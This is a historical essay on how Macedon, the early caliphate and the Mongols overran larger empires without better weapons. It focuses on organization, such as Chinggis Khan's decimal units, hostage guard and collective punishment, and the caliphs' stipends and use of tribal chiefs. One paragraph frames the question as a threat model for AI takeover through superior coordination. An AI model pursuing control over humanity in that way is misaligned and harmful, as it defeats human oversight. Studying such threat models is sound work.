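# Rapid conquests won without technological superiority: the Mongol, early Islamic and Macedonian cases, and what they imply about AI takeover

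## The three conquests and how fast they were

The Macedonian conquest of Persia (334 to 323 BC), the early Islamic conquests (from the 630s AD to the early 700s) and the Mongol conquests (1206 to 1279) are among the best-known cases of a small people quickly overrunning much larger states. Each produced an empire of more than five million square kilometres, bigger than today's European Union. The conquerors came from the edges of the rich world of their day and fought with weapons much like their enemies'.

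### Macedon against Persia

Macedon was a kingdom north of Greece. Its king, Philip II, defeated Athens and Thebes in 338 BC, put most of the Greek cities under his leadership and prepared to invade Persia. An assassin killed him in 336. His son Alexander, then twenty, took over the army and the plan, and crossed into what is now Turkey in 334.

His target was the Achaemenid Empire, which stretched from Egypt and the Aegean coast to the edge of India. Its kings ruled through provincial governors called satraps. Alexander beat the local satraps at the river Granicus in 334 and the Persian king, Darius III, at Issus in 333. Instead of chasing Darius, he went south along the coast, took the island city of Tyre after a seven-month siege, and entered Egypt almost unopposed. In 331 he beat Darius again at Gaugamela, in what is now northern Iraq, and took Babylon, Susa and Persepolis within months.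 Darius's own officers murdered him in 330, but Alexander needed until 327 to subdue the northeast, roughly today's Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. His men refused to go beyond the Punjab in 326, and he died in Babylon in 323.

Historians usually put the invasion force at 35,000 to 50,000 men; the higher figures include an advance party that Philip had already sent across. Their estimates of the whole Persian Empire's population range from under 20 million to about 35 million. Macedon may have had around a million people.

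### The first Muslim armies against Byzantium and Persia

When Muhammad died in 632, his followers controlled most of Arabia. Abu Bakr, the first caliph ("successor"), spent about a year subduing breakaway tribes. The Muslims then attacked both great powers to their north, which had recently finished a ruinous war with each other. Byzantium, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, held Syria, Palestine and Egypt, while Sasanian Persia held Iraq and Iran.

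Muslim forces were fighting in Syria by 634 and destroyed the main Byzantine army there at the river Yarmuk in 636. At about the same time (the sources give different years), another force beat the Persians at al-Qadisiyya in Iraq and then took their capital, Ctesiphon. Egypt fell between 639 and 642. A victory at Nihavand in 642 broke the last large Persian army, and the last Sasanian king died a fugitive in 651. Civil war among the Muslims then slowed the expansion for some years. It picked up again under the Umayyad dynasty, which came to power in 661. Carthage fell in 698, the invasion of Spain began in 711, and other armies reached the Indus and the lands beyond the Oxus in the same period. Persia disappeared as a state, while Byzantium lost its richest provinces but kept Constantinople and most of Anatolia.

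Modern estimates for the Muslim army at the Yarmuk mostly fall between 20,000 and 40,000. For al-Qadisiyya they are lower, perhaps 6,000 to 12,000. The two empires had tens of millions of subjects between them, but there is no good estimate of Arabia's population.

### The Mongols against nearly everyone

Temüjin, the son of a murdered chieftain, spent decades fighting and absorbing the other peoples of the Mongolian steppe. In 1206 an assembly of chiefs recognised him as ruler of all these peoples, under the title Chinggis Khan (often spelled Genghis Khan). Ringmar (2019), in *The Mongol Khanates*, puts his subjects at perhaps one million people and his army at no more than 100,000 men. Other estimates of the army's size during his lifetime range from 50,000 to 75,000. China alone had about a hundred times as many people as the Mongols.

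The Mongols started with their neighbours, and the Tangut kingdom of Western Xia accepted their terms in 1210. They then attacked the Jin, the dynasty of the Jurchen people in northern China, and took its capital, on the site of modern Beijing, in 1215. They conquered Qara Khitai in Central Asia in 1218 and attacked the Khwarazmian Empire in 1219. It collapsed within about two years. Chinggis Khan died in 1227. His sons and grandsons conquered the rest of the Jin in 1234, subjected the Russian principalities between 1237 and 1240, defeated Polish and Hungarian armies in 1241 and sacked Baghdad in 1258. The Mamluks of Egypt stopped them in Palestine in 1260. The war against the Song dynasty of southern China lasted until 1279, when Chinggis Khan's grandson Kublai completed the conquest of China.

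### Measuring the speed

The areas for the caliphate and the Mongol Empire come from Taagepera (1997), *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, which lists them by date, mostly as measured from maps in historical atlases. The area for Alexander's empire is a single peak value from a list of 62 large empires in Turchin, Adams and Hall (2006), *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States*. The yearly gains below are the area gained divided by the number of years.

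| Conquest | Dates | Years taken | Area at start (million km²) | Area at end (million km²) | Average gain per year (million km²) | Source of areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macedonian | 334–323 BC | 11 | small (Macedon and Greece) | 5.2 | a little under 0.5 | Turchin and colleagues |
| Early Islamic, first phase | 632–655 | 23 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 0.19 | Taagepera |
| Early Islamic, whole | 632–720 | 88 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 0.10 | Taagepera |
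| Mongol, under Chinggis Khan | 1206–1227 | 21 | 4 | 13.5 | 0.45 | Taagepera |
| Mongol, whole | 1206–1279 | 73 | 4 | 22 | 0.25 | Taagepera |

Alexander and Chinggis Khan conquered land at nearly the same average rate, but Chinggis Khan sustained it for about twice as long. His fastest gains came between 1215 and 1222, when the Mongol Empire grew from 5 to 11 million square kilometres. It added more land in those seven years than Alexander ever held.

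Taagepera's table shows that the Ottoman Empire, a more ordinary success, took from 1307 to 1683 to reach its peak of 5.2 million square kilometres, the same size as Alexander's empire. He defines a state's "rise time" as the years it needs to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum stable size. The longest he found was Russia's, at about 240 years. If we treat the peak areas in his table as maximum stable sizes, the rise time was roughly 65 years for the caliphate and roughly 40 for the Mongol Empire.

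These figures make the conquests look more impressive than they were, partly because taking over a working state is quicker than building one. In an earlier paper, *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), Taagepera asked whether Alexander created an empire or merely seized the Persian one. Persia had covered some 5.5 million square kilometres at its height around 500 BC, and most of what Alexander ruled lay inside its old borders. The historian Sean Manning discusses the same mechanism for Cyrus, Persia's founder, in *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020). A conqueror who takes over an existing political organization doesn't have to fight every city and tribe in turn and then introduce taxes and conscription to each. Rome, by contrast, took a century or two to subdue places like Iberia and Britain, where every valley had governed itself.

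Geography also helped. Turchin and colleagues found that nearly 80 percent of the empires they listed were wider from east to west than from north to south, which they attribute to expansion being easier within one ecological zone. The Mongols spread quickly along the steppe, and more slowly and less completely into the farmland beside it. The Arabs came from the subtropical desert, which continues across North Africa. Much of both empires was therefore sparsely populated. The Song, with their cities, rivers and dense population, held out against the Mongols for more than forty years.

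### How far to trust the numbers

Areas are the most reliable numbers available, but they are still rough. Taagepera warned of an error of about 10 percent. He also counted a territory as conquered from the first year of unbroken tribute, so the Mongol total includes Russian forest principalities that paid the Mongols but that no Mongol army occupied. Atlases disagree with each other, and one that he consulted gives the Mongols 27.5 million square kilometres in 1280, compared with his 22 million. Manning checked a single entry, Achaemenid Persia, by adding up the areas of the modern countries on its territory, and got 6.9 million square kilometres instead of 5.5 million. The totals depend heavily on whether one counts deserts that no official ever visited. Still, even with an error of a third, Alexander's pace would be more than twenty times that of the Ottomans.

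Figures for army sizes are much less reliable. In *The Pitfalls of Using Ancient Population, Army and Casualty Data*, Keenan-Jones and Hebblewhite (2019) examined the ancient figures for Alexander's three main battles against the Persians. Arrian, the ancient writer historians generally trust most on Alexander, reports that the Persians at Gaugamela outnumbered the Macedonians 22 to 1 but lost 3,000 men for every Macedonian killed. For Issus, three other ancient writers give loss ratios between 244 to 1 and 604 to 1. Greek and Roman authors habitually understated their own side's numbers and exaggerated the enemy's, and there is usually no source from the other side to check them against. Keenan-Jones and Hebblewhite conclude that none of the three battles has figures good enough to enter in a dataset.

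Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC, gave an earlier Persian army, the one that invaded Greece in 480 BC, more than two and a half million fighting men. *The Number Problem in the Persian Wars 480-479 BCE*, a post on Manning's blog, suggests that about 40,000 soldiers, together with Greek allies picked up on the way, would have been enough for the campaign. It explains the difference partly by noting that people who had never seen a large army had no way to judge its size. Such figures may not even be failed attempts at counting. *Some Terrifying Numbers* (2020), from the same blog, proposes looking for the same number in stories about different armies, since a figure that recurs probably did not come from a headcount. If Herodotus's figure didn't either, dividing it by ten or fifty is not a sound way to estimate the army's real size.

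Population figures are hardly better. *Collections* (2023), a blog essay on ancient demography, points out that scholars in other fields often borrow ancient population estimates without realising how weak the evidence for them is. The Roman Empire left far more evidence than most ancient states, yet modern estimates of its peak population still mostly range from 55 to 75 million, with some above 100 million. Taagepera described work on the populations of past empires as "largely guessing", so he chose to study their areas instead.

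The narratives have their own problems, which differ by case. The surviving accounts of Alexander date from about three centuries after his death or later, though they draw on books by eyewitnesses. The long Arabic histories of the first Islamic conquests took shape in the eighth and ninth centuries, and the only accounts from closer to the events are scattered passages in Greek, Syriac and Armenian. Almost no Persian accounts of either conquest survive.

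The Mongols are the exception here, because the people they conquered wrote a great deal. Juzjani and Juvayni both wrote their histories around 1260. Juzjani, a Persian chronicler hostile to the Mongols, had seen the invasion himself, and Juvayni held high office under them. Chroniclers of the invasions were still careless with figures, reporting more than a million dead in single Persian cities, which is more people than those cities could plausibly have held. The Mongols had their own reasons for letting such stories spread.

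It is safe to say that the conquerors came from far smaller populations than their enemies, but the claim that they were heavily outnumbered on the battlefield is shaky because it rests on the inflated figures.

### The puzzle

The attackers also had less money, at least at first. Ancient writers report that Alexander set out in debt. Arabia had no revenue comparable to the taxes of Egypt or Iraq, and the Mongols depended on settled peoples for many manufactured goods.

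Better equipment did not make up the difference either. Technological superiority, in the narrow sense, means having better weapons, armour, siege engines or ships than the enemy. The Muslim armies had almost none, and the Byzantine and Persian heavy cavalry probably wore better armour than they did. The Mongols' composite bow, made of wood and horn, was an excellent weapon, but steppe peoples had used similar bows for centuries and many of the Mongols' enemies had them too. The Mongols were also plainly inferior at sieges at first. The Macedonians are the weakest example of conquest without better equipment, because they had good siege engines and their infantry carried the sarissa, a two-handed pike much longer than a normal spear. But a sarissa is a long pole with an iron point, which any Persian workshop could have made, and it was of little use to men who had not drilled with it.

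The obvious remaining explanation is organizational advantage, an edge in how a side recruits, commands, supplies and informs its people and keeps them loyal, regardless of their equipment. Luck and the condition of the enemy also matter. People disagree about whether good organization is itself a kind of technology. If it is, "without technological superiority" is the wrong description of these wars.

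The question has attracted people who study AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. One common picture of takeover depends on AI systems inventing weapons that humans cannot match. If Macedonians, Arabs and Mongols could win quickly with ordinary weapons, such inventions might not be necessary, and AI systems that were merely much better than people at coordinating might be dangerous sooner. The strength of the comparison depends on what gave the conquerors their advantage.

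## How Chinggis Khan replaced clan loyalty with appointed units

The peoples of the twelfth-century Mongolian steppe could raise large armies but had trouble keeping them together. A chief's power consisted of the herders who camped with him. If he lost a battle, kept too much of the plunder or died, the lesser chiefs under him could take their followers and animals to another chief's camp. Such defections both hurt and helped Temüjin before he became Chinggis Khan, and much of what he did in 1206 made them harder.

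Most of what historians know about Chinggis Khan's rise comes from the *Secret History of the Mongols*, an anonymous Mongolian account written between 1228 and the early 1250s. Its chronology is unreliable, and its author reshaped some scenes for effect. But the author was willing to include unflattering material, such as the young Temüjin's murder of his half-brother, which the official chronicles leave out.

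### Followers who came and went

Temüjin was about eight when Tatars poisoned his father. According to the *Secret History*, nearly all the father's followers then left with a related clan, the Tayichiud, and the widow and her children lived on roots, fish and small game. Other chronicles suggest that the father's brothers stood by her, but they agree that most of his followers left.

As a young man, Temüjin allied with Toghrul, who ruled the Kereyit people, and with Jamukha, a childhood friend. When he and Jamukha later fell out and parted, men from more than a dozen groups came over to Temüjin, some with their brothers and some alone. Several of his noble relatives chose him as khan and swore to obey him in war. Jamukha defeated Temüjin badly around 1187, but according to the *Secret History*, two groups of warriors, the Uru'ut and the Mangqut, left Jamukha right afterwards and joined Temüjin.

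In 1202, before a battle with the Tatars, Temüjin ordered his men not to stop for plunder until they had won, and promised to share it out afterwards. Three of his relatives, including two who had made him khan, took plunder anyway. He confiscated it, and they went over to his enemies. A year later Toghrul attacked him, and Temüjin retreated with 2,600 men, according to the *Secret History*. He recovered within months, defeated Toghrul and took over the Kereyit.

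A leader in this position can't easily enforce discipline, because the people he punishes can leave and join a rival. By 1206 Temüjin had beaten or absorbed every rival in Mongolia that his followers might have joined.

### The reform, step by step

In 1204, on the eve of war with the Naiman of western Mongolia, Chinggis Khan counted his men and grouped them into tens, hundreds and thousands. In 1206 he extended this decimal organization to the whole population. A "thousand" was both a regiment and a group of households that was supposed to be able to send about a thousand soldiers. Its families herded, moved camp and paid their dues under the commander who led their men to war. Units of 10,000 ranked above the thousands.

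The *Secret History* names 88 commanders for 95 of these thousands. The list isn't an exact record of 1206, because it includes Quyildar, who died of wounds in 1203 according to the same book. The list is still the best evidence for how the new units came about.

Many of the people in these units came from defeated enemies. Temüjin treated the Tatars worst. His men killed the males who stood taller than the linchpin of a cart wheel and divided up the rest as slaves. He broke up most of the Kereyit and handed them out in groups to his own followers. He let the Merkit, who had once kidnapped his wife, stay together after they submitted, but they rebelled, and he then scattered them "down to the last one". The Naiman lost their ruling house and also passed to new masters. He made an exception for Toghrul's brother Jaqa Gambu, whose daughters had married into Temüjin's family, and let him keep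 his followers. Jaqa Gambu later broke away, and one of Temüjin's generals had to hunt him down. That episode explains the policy better than any principle about clans does, because it shows that a defeated people kept together under its own nobles could break away as a group.

The commanders came from varied backgrounds. Muqali, who received 10,000 men in the east, came from a family of hereditary servants. Jelme's father, a blacksmith, had given him to Temüjin to saddle his horse and open his door. Jebe, later one of the great Mongol generals, had fought for the Tayichiud and shot a horse from under Temüjin. Two horse-herders, Badai and Kishiliq, received commands because they had warned Temüjin of Toghrul's attack in 1203. A shepherd named Degei had to form his thousand from unregistered people. There weren't enough people left for Güchügür, a carpenter, so the other commanders each gave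 up some of theirs. A unit assembled this way had no chief before the one the khan appointed.

Ringmar describes this as the abolition of aristocratic titles and promotion by merit. That is roughly right for the men just below the top, as long as merit includes loyalty. When Chinggis Khan hands out commands in the *Secret History*, he talks mostly about past services: who stayed with him, who warned him, who sucked the blood from his wound. Some of these men became superb generals, but he had not chosen them by competition. The system did not apply to the ruling family. His mother, brothers and sons received thousands of households as their share of the property, which gave his heirs armies of their own when they later quarrelled.

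Chinggis also forbade men to leave their ten, hundred or thousand for another, according to the Persian historian Juvayni. The authorities executed offenders in front of the troops and severely punished anyone who took them in. The second punishment was probably more useful, because the old system had depended on chiefs who were glad to receive another chief's men. The Franciscan friar John of Plano Carpini, who visited in the 1240s, similarly reports that nobody dared to stay anywhere except where the emperor had put him (translated in Dawson's *Mission to Asia*, 1966). The emperor assigned places to the chiefs, the chiefs to the captains of a thousand, and so on down to the captains of ten.

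The khan's guard, the keshig, had 80 night guards and 70 day guards in 1204. In 1206 Chinggis Khan raised it to 10,000 men, about a tenth of the nominal strength of his 95 units of a thousand. The recruits were largely the sons of his commanders. Each captain sent a son, who brought a younger brother and ten companions if his father commanded a thousand men, five if he commanded a hundred, and three if he commanded ten. Their home units supplied their horses and equipment.

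This arrangement gave the khan a permanent bodyguard and let him get to know the next generation of officers before he had to promote them. It also gave him hostages. A commander who thought of leaving with his thousand had to consider that the khan held at least one of his sons, and usually two, and could have them killed. The guardsmen had their own reasons to be loyal, because an ordinary member of the guard ranked above a captain of a thousand outside it, and the captain was held to be at fault if the two quarrelled.

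Finally, Chinggis Khan turned the 1202 rule about plunder into a general one. Warriors who keep whatever they grab have a reason to stop fighting as soon as they reach the enemy's tents, and they owe their leader little for what they take. According to Ringmar, the new system divided a captured city's goods by a formula, from ten percent for the khan and his family down to smaller shares for widows and orphans. A man who guarded the spare horses at the back could therefore expect something too. According to John of Plano Carpini's *History of the Mongols*, the Mongols put to death anyone who ran for the spoils before the battle was won. Badai and Kishiliq received the special privilege of keeping what they took themselves. The *Secret History* also has Chinggis Khan order his adopted brother Shigi Qutuqu, a Tatar foundling, to keep a written register of how he had divided up the people.

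### One man in a unit of ten

The best-known part of the system is its discipline in battle. John had travelled to Mongolia as an envoy of Pope Innocent IV between 1245 and 1247, and part of his job was to find out how the Mongols fought. Dawson prints his fullest account of the rules, which he presents as part of the army's organization under Chinggis Khan:

- If one or more men of a ten run away, all ten die.
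- If a whole ten runs away, the rest of its hundred die, unless they flee too.
- If one or more men of a ten advance boldly and the others don't follow, the others die.
- If the enemy captures one or more men of a ten and their companions don't rescue them, the companions die.

A soldier whose unit of ten is under heavy pressure might think he has a 30 percent chance of being killed if he stays and a 10 percent chance if he runs. (The numbers are invented.) With no punishment, he runs, and the other nine do the same for the same reason. An ordinary death penalty for deserters helps only if somebody catches them. If he expects his own side to execute one runaway in ten, his total risk from running is 10 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 90, or 19 percent, which is still lower than the risk of staying. He is better off staying only if the chance of execution is above about 22 percent.

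In most armies, deserters are hard to catch because battles are confusing, officers don't know every man, and a deserter's friends may cover for him. Under the collective penalty, those friends die if he gets away, so they have a strong reason to talk him out of running, restrain him or bring him back. They also know his face and will be the first to notice that he has gone. If he likes them, he has to accept that his escape may get nine people he has lived with for years killed.

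The last two rules worked differently, by making it less dangerous to be brave. A man who charges ahead normally risks finding himself alone, but in a Mongol ten he could expect the others to follow him, and to rescue him if the enemy captured him, because they would be put to death if they didn't.

Once one man has escaped, though, the threat gives the other nine no reason to stay, because they face death whatever they do. The rule for the hundred even spares the remaining ninety if they join the flight. This makes sense because Mongol armies often retreated on purpose to draw their pursuers into an ambush. John adds that only those who failed to retreat in a body were punished, so the rules in effect forbade splitting up. They made it unlikely that a single man would start a panic, but they gave little protection against a panic that had already spread, and none if the soldiers stopped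 believing that anyone would be left to enforce them.

John writes that in Hungary in 1241 the Mongols were so frightened that they all tried to flee, until their commander Batu, a grandson of Chinggis Khan, drew his sword and told them that if they fled, not one would escape. John presumably heard this second-hand, and the story may have been embellished in retelling, but people who knew the Mongols evidently found it believable that a whole Mongol army might flee.

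We don't know how often commanders killed nine men because a tenth had fled. John gives no example, and doing it often would have lost the army many men. The shorter version of his text, which circulated separately, prescribes death for the deserter himself and for men who fail to follow or rescue their comrades, but it doesn't include the rule that all ten die when one runs. Simon of Saint-Quentin, a Dominican friar who went to the Mongols with another papal embassy in the same years, describes a similar pyramid of commanders in his *History of the Tartars*, with death for anyone who disobeys. His units have five, ten and twenty men, so he had probably misunderstood something. There is good evidence for strict obedience in small units, but the evidence for killing all ten comes mainly from John.

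### How much of this was new

The decimal units long predated Temüjin. The Xiongnu, who dominated the steppe from about 200 BC, already had commanders of a thousand, a hundred and ten, according to the Chinese historian Sima Qian. The Jurchen of the Jin dynasty had also grouped households in this way. Temüjin was also not the first to have a large guard. In the *Secret History*, his old ally Toghrul has a bodyguard of a thousand men.

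The mixing was incomplete as well. In Ringmar's account, each ten drew its men from different sections of Mongol society. The *Secret History* shows mixed thousands, such as the carpenter's, but never describes who was in a single ten, and it would have been natural for neighbours and brothers to serve together. Chinggis Khan broke up the groups he distrusted and left the others whole. Three allied chiefs who had married into his family kept their own followers: 3,000 Onggirat, 2,000 Ikires and 5,000 Önggüt, which together made up ten of the 95 thousands. The Oirat, a forest people who submitted soon afterwards, kept their chief too. Chinggis Khan even let a favoured cook, Önggür, gather his scattered Baya'ut kinsmen into one unit as a reward.

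A more radical objection is that there were no clans to break. In *The Headless State*, the anthropologist David Sneath (2007) argues that the historical record gives no sound basis for seeing the steppe as a world of clans and tribes. In his view, nineteenth-century theorists believed that societies without a state must run on kinship, and they projected this belief onto the nomads. He argues that noble houses ruled the steppe and together exercised something like the power of a state, even when no king stood above them. If Sneath is right, Chinggis Khan replaced many lords with one in 1206, rather than replacing kinship with government.

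Reviewers were divided over Sneath's *The Headless State*. Elverskog praised it as "dynamite". Khazanov (2010) objected that anthropologists hadn't invented the language of kinship and descent, because the nomads used it themselves, whether the descent was real or fictitious. Kradin (2013) pointed to the genealogies in the *Secret History*, on which the Mongol khans based their claims to rank. He added that earlier scholars had never denied that the steppe had aristocrats, so it was unclear what Sneath had discovered.

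Both critics also use modern evidence. Khazanov cites the president of Kazakhstan telling his citizens to know seven generations of their ancestors, and Kradin cites the favours that cousins still do for each other among the Buryats, a people related to the Mongols. Evidence from eight hundred years later is weak. The genealogies are better evidence, but they mostly concern ruling families, and a noble pedigree fits Sneath's theory at least as well as theirs. Khazanov concedes that kinship ties had apparently weakened considerably by Chinggis Khan's time, though scholars disagree about how far. When Temüjin left Jamukha, men from a dozen different groups came over to him in ones and twos, which also suggests that these ties had weakened.

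The explanation for why the Mongol army held together does not depend much on this dispute. Before 1206, a chief's followers were loyal to him, and he could take them elsewhere, whether they were his relatives, his subjects or a mix of both. Both sides can accept that this largely stopped after 1206. "Clan loyalty" is a loose name for what Chinggis Khan replaced, and "loyalty to lesser lords" would be safer.

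Chinggis Khan went further than earlier rulers and combined his measures in a new way. Earlier rulers had placed decimal ranks on top of existing chiefs, while he had killed or demoted most of the chiefs first. Nearly every household in Mongolia now belonged to a numbered unit whose commander owed his position to the khan, had a son in the khan's guard and received his plunder through the khan's officials. Each of these measures would have been weaker alone. The ban on changing units, for example, would have had little effect while Toghrul or Jamukha was still taking in deserters.

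The appointments didn't stay open to men of low birth for long. Chinggis Khan promised many of his commanders that their descendants would inherit their posts, and within a generation or two the blacksmith's and servants' families had become an aristocracy. Unlike the old aristocracy, they owed their rank to Chinggis Khan's family alone.

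## Faith, pay and tribe in the first Muslim armies

Chinggis Khan made his army loyal largely by killing or demoting the chiefs his soldiers might have followed instead of him. The first caliphs, by contrast, left most of Arabia's tribes and chiefs in place. The caliphs' soldiers marched and settled alongside their kin, and many had fought against Medina, the caliphs' capital in western Arabia, only a few years earlier. Yet the armies did not split along tribal lines. Historians have explained this by faith, hunger, greed, statecraft and a common Arab identity.

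### The wars of 632 to 633

Muhammad had brought the tribes together through war, agreements, gifts and marriages. When he died, many of them thought their obligations had ended. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Ridda Wars*, the rebels regarded their pact with him as personal and refused to send the alms tax to Medina. *Muhammad and the Believers* (Donner 2010) recounts that some groups offered to keep up the religious observances but not the payments. Others followed new prophets, such as Talha among the Asad tribe and Musaylima among the Hanifa, who held the oasis where Riyadh now stands. Later Muslims called the whole revolt the *ridda*, meaning "going back" or apostasy, although the tribes that only withheld the tax were rejecting a government more than a religion.

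Abu Bakr insisted on the tax. He sent out several forces, most led by men of the Quraysh, Muhammad's tribe in Mecca. His best general, Khalid ibn al-Walid, defeated Talha and then marched on Musaylima, picking up groups on the way that had been waiting to see who would win. Musaylima died in the battle that followed, and by the spring of 633 Medina controlled the peninsula.

The wars also changed how Arabians fought. Earlier campaigns had been raids, which ended when the raiders had taken the animals they came for, and large coalitions tended to dissolve if the fighting dragged on. Some of Abu Bakr's forces stayed in the field for a year or more, moving from target to target. Donner argues that men who campaigned together for so long formed ties beyond their tribes. They also needed regular supplies. The Arabic histories mention a protected state pasture at al-Rabadha, east of Medina, and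 archaeologists have found massive deposits of camel bones there from about this period. Donner thinks the caliphs may have fed their armies from this pasture, but he warns that nobody has fully published the find.

*The Early Islamic Conquests* (Donner 1981) describes the society that came out of these wars as having three layers. Townsmen from Mecca, Medina and nearby al-Ta'if ruled, the tribes that had stayed loyal ranked below them, and the defeated were at the bottom. Abu Bakr kept former rebels out of his armies because he didn't trust them and thought they didn't deserve a share of the spoils.

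His successor Umar could not keep this up. The Persians destroyed a Muslim army in Iraq at the Battle of the Bridge, in 634 or 635, and the loyal tribes could not supply enough men for the larger war that followed. Umar began to recruit the rebels. Even Talha, the former prophet, fought at al-Qadisiyya. When he was slow to return from a reconnaissance mission in a later campaign, his fellow Muslims feared that he had gone over to the Persians. Umar ordered his commander in Iraq not to put any of the rebel leaders in charge of even a hundred men.

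### Pay, chiefs and garrison towns

Umar had now armed thousands of men whom Medina had recently beaten and gathered them in large groups. Donner thinks the main question is why they didn't rebel during the conquests, and much of his answer concerns pay.

Under Umar, officials drew up the diwan, a register of the people entitled to a share of the booty and taxes that were starting to reach Medina. Most of them were soldiers, who received a regular stipend. Its size depended mainly on how early a man had joined. In Iraq, those who had fought under Khalid in the first campaign received the most, those who came in the second wave less, and those who arrived for al-Qadisiyya or later less still. The top rate there was 2,000 dirhams (silver coins) a year. Umar made exceptions when it suited him, granting generous stipends to Muhammad's widows and to some Persian cavalrymen who had changed sides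 and whose skills the Muslims needed.

Booty gives a soldier a reason to stay until his commander divides it, but after a good campaign he may prefer to take his share home. A stipend lasts only as long as the government that pays it survives and keeps him on its list, so a soldier who rebelled would lose all future payments. Because stipends were ranked by date, former rebels earned less than loyal veterans but still had something to lose.

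The army had some units of ten and a hundred men that cut across tribal lines, but the caliphs didn't try to abolish tribes. Donner argues that they needed tribes to keep track of their soldiers. If a man deserted and went back to his relatives in Arabia, the officer of a mixed unit had little hope of finding him, but his chief would know his family and probably where he was. A man could also lie about his unit much more easily than about his tribe. The caliphs could use chiefs to keep hold of soldiers, whereas the Mongols made a soldier's comrades answer for him with their lives.

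This made the chiefs both useful and dangerous, so Medina gave them extra rewards for their loyalty. After the disastrous defeat at the Battle of the Bridge, a chief named Jarir agreed to bring his tribe, the Bajila, to Iraq only in return for more than the normal share of booty. According to some accounts, the Bajila made up a quarter of the army at al-Qadisiyya. Abu Bakr had already given his sister in marriage to the chief of the Kinda, whom he had pardoned for rebelling. Other chiefs received estates or attended the governor's audiences, and chiefs apparently also handed out their tribesmen's stipends. All this raised the chiefs' standing among their own people, but the gain depended on the state, so a chief who rebelled would lose much of it.

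The soldiers mostly settled in new garrison towns instead of spreading out over the conquered land. The most important were Kufa and Basra in Iraq and Fustat (now part of Cairo) in Egypt. Kufa had streets laid out around a central square, with plots along them for particular tribes, but so many immigrants arrived that the authorities had to change the plan several times. In Syria the conquerors seem mostly to have moved into existing towns.

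Concentrating the soldiers made them easier to pay and call up. It also kept a small number of Arabic speakers from being absorbed by the speakers of Aramaic, Coptic and Persian around them. Armies from Basra conquered much of Iran. Village headmen and local landowners largely ran the countryside and collected the taxes.

Donner gives different reasons for this separation in his two books. In the later one, he stresses piety, saying that the conquerors wanted to live apart from people whose observance they considered too lax. In the earlier one, he stresses control over the nomads, whom the townsmen of Mecca and Medina had always feared. Recruiting a nomad and settling him in Kufa removed a fighting man from the desert. Umar reportedly said, "The sooner one settles, the sooner one receives a stipend." Kufa's location supports this second reason. Ctesiphon, the old Persian capital, would have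 been a better place to supervise the Iraqis, but Kufa lay on the edge of the desert, where a garrison could watch the tribes of northeastern Arabia.

### Rival explanations

Pay could not have started the conquests, because the money for it came from them. Historians have therefore looked for other motives.

Later Muslim writers explained the victories by God's help, and they had good reason to, because this justified Muslim rule in their own day. Donner explains them without miracles. In his view, Muhammad's followers saw themselves first as "Believers", in a movement also open to pious Jews and Christians. They thought the Last Judgement was near, so they urgently wanted to establish a righteous order before it came. Donner doesn't claim every recruit understood this. Most of the tribesmen probably knew a few phrases for prayer and had heard that a prophet promised them riches in this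 world and paradise in the next.

Early in the twentieth century, the Italian historian Leone Caetani and the German Carl Heinrich Becker explained the conquests by Arabia's economy instead. Caetani thought the peninsula had long been drying out, pushing its people northward. Becker also saw the conquests as a migration driven mainly by need and greed, although he thought Islam gave it unity. Caetani doubted the religious explanation, and the title of his essay in *The Expansion of the Early Islamic State*, a collection edited by Donner (2008), refers to the conquerors' "supposed religious fervour".

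Donner rejects the theory that hunger drove the conquests, for four reasons. The evidence that Arabia was drying out is thin. A slow decline should have produced a trickle of the poorest people, not a sudden burst of conquest. Most of the emigrants stayed together in garrison towns instead of spreading out to farm good land. Umar reportedly had trouble finding enough recruits, which would be odd in an overpopulated country. This last argument is the weakest, since hungry people don't necessarily want to join an army.

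*Meccan Trade and the Rise of Islam* (Crone 1987) gives a more political account of self-interest. Crone argues that Arabian tribesmen expected practical services from their gods and dropped those that failed to provide them. She repeats a story that the Hanifa had an idol made of dates and butter, which they ate during a famine. Muhammad's God offered the tribes something new, a common state and a programme of conquest, and also approved of their fighting spirit and their pride in their people. This explains how so many could convert so quickly without any spiritual crisis. But some of Crone's evidence for the tribesmen's attitude comes from modern travellers' reports about the Bedouin, more than a thousand years after the conquests. The Hanifa are also a doubtful example, since large numbers of them died fighting for Musaylima.

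In *The Early Islamic Conquests*, Donner puts the creation of a state at the centre of his account. The ruling townsmen taxed the tribes, drafted their men and sent them to different fronts under commanders the caliph chose. They may have expanded for several reasons: religious duty, trade, taxes, and the need for somewhere to put armed nomads. Donner calls Islam the ultimate cause of the conquests because it made this state possible, but he says they succeeded first of all through organization. He thinks they might have gone very well even if Byzantium and Persia had not recently exhausted each other.

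Robert Hoyland's book *In God's Path* (2015) calls the conquests Arab rather than Islamic and compares them to the movements of Goths and other peoples on the edges of the Roman Empire. His article *Reflections on the Identity of the Arabian Conquerors* (2017) repeats the book's warning that the conquerors were "neither all Arabs nor all Muslims". In a review of the book, Donner (2015) replied that the Goths produced neither a new scripture nor a single leader with religious authority over them all. He also pointed out that none of the conquerors' surviving seventh-century documents calls them Arabs.

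The fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun had already combined several of these ideas. His word *asabiyya* means the group solidarity that lets a people conquer and rule. He thought it was strongest among people who lived hard lives and depended on their kin, as desert nomads did. In his view, religion added to it by calming rivalries and giving everyone the same goal, but a preacher without a loyal group behind him would fail. This fits an army of tribes that had often fought each other. But solidarity is hard to measure except by looking at who won, and then it can't also explain the victory. Ibn Khaldun's examples include the battles of the Yarmuk and al-Qadisiyya, where he accepted figures of 400,000 and 120,000 for the enemy armies.

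### Timing, Christian allies and wealth

Arabs had raided the settled lands long before Islam. In *Seizing the Fertile Crescent*, a review of Hoyland's book, Holland mentions a destructive raid on Syria in 610 and notes that desert raiders rarely founded lasting empires. The wish for plunder was therefore not new in the 630s, and neither was tribal solidarity. A severe drought could explain why the conquests began then, but nobody has shown that there was one. The religion and the state were both new, which counts in their favour as explanations, but they arrived together, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. The weakness of the two empires was also new, and Hoyland's comparison with the Goths relies on it more than Donner's theory does.

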